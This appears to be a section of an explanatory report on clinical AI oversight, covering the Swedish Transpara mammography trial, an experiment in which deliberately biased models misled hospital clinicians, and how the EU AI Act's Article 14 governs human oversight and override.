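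The radiologists often disagreed with the software. It rated 655 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9%, or about 255. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it was important for radiologists to have the final say, since following every such alert would have meant about 400 more recalls on top of the group's 1,110.

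The trial can't show how much the marks helped, because the AI group also had the risk scores and a different reading procedure. It also didn't compare the marks with a fuller explanation. The sixteen radiologists who read the images worked at a single unit, and most had more than five years' experience. They used one type of scanner and one AI product. Less experienced readers might have overruled the software less often, or with worse judgment.

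### Why an approved device may not learn freely

The trial used Transpara 1.7.0 throughout. If the software had changed after every disagreement, the trial would have tested a series of slightly different products, and a hospital could not be sure that the version it bought would perform as well. This is a major reason for limiting how an approved medical device learns.

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. A manufacturer could use radiologists' corrections to retrain its model under such a plan, but only to make the kinds of changes the plan describes. The EU's AI Act similarly allows a high-risk system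 to keep learning without a new assessment if the provider has planned and documented the changes beforehand.

Clinicians' decisions are also risky training data because it can take years to find out whether they were right. In the Swedish trial, radiologists did not call back 51,933 women in the AI group. If the software had immediately learned from these decisions as "normal" examples, up to 82 of the examples would have come from women later diagnosed with cancer. That is less than 0.2% of the normal examples but almost 20% of the group's known cancers. Some of these tumours may not have been visible at the time, but the software would have learned to ignore the visible ones that the radiologists had missed. A manufacturer can avoid this by waiting for biopsy results and cancer registry data before retraining the model.

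The radiologists could learn during the trial, even though the software was fixed. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at using the software as they saw the results of further tests on women they had called back. The increase from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance. But a hospital can give its staff this kind of feedback without changing the model or seeking a regulator's approval.

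### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions, test results and chest X-rays for patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

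Clinicians first worked without AI and then saw predictions from two kinds of model, ordinary and deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. The biased models' heatmaps could highlight areas unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
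|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy far more than ordinary predictions raised it. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 points of that loss, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, so a moderate benefit is possible, but the heatmaps did not make biased advice safe.

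The experiment used written cases, and clinicians might take more care with real patients. The participants were also generalists, who may find it harder than radiologists to tell that a heatmap has highlighted the wrong part of a lung. A simpler explanation, such as "this prediction relies mainly on the patient's age", might have exposed the bias better. Still, the result suggests that showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation is not enough to enable them to review it. They also need enough knowledge to recognise a bad basis, and a reason to look for one.

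### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU's AI Act deals with this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
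- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or stop it safely.

People can sometimes interpret an output correctly without an explanation of the model. In the Swedish trial, 3,800 examinations received a Transpara score of 10, while the whole AI group had about 420 known cancers. Even if all of those cancers had scored 10, about 89% of the women with that score would have had no known cancer. A radiologist might think a 10 means that cancer is almost certain, and a sentence giving these figures would help them interpret the score better than a diagram of the neural network would. Article 14 mentions taking into account the available "interpretation tools and methods", but it doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation.

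Being able to override a model's output is also different from being able to correct the model. A radiologist who rejects an alert fixes one decision, but Article 14 does not require the software to learn from it. People may also fail to use their power to override, as the coding testers did when they approved dangerous commands. A hospital could test its oversight by occasionally inserting old examinations with known results and wrong AI scores, then counting how many of the wrong scores its radiologists catch.

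Article 14 has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Double reading in the Swedish trial was less independent because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

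None of this applies yet. The requirements for Annex III uses are postponed to December 2027, as described earlier. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2028 date covers medical devices that need an outside assessment before they go on sale, which would include most diagnostic software. The European Parliament and Council have also allowed the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products where the existing product law gives people the same protection.

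Code completion, marketing text and invoice processing will normally stay outside Article 14, though the purpose matters more than the technology. Extracting totals from invoices is not high-risk, for example, but extracting qualifications from CVs and ranking the applicants would be. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system intended mainly to detect fraud does not count as high-risk, even if it otherwise would. Fraud alerts are hard to check, and both missed fraud and false alarms are expensive, yet the Act won't require suppliers to help analysts interpret or override an alert. A bank that wants its analysts to be able to do this will have to ask for it in the contract.
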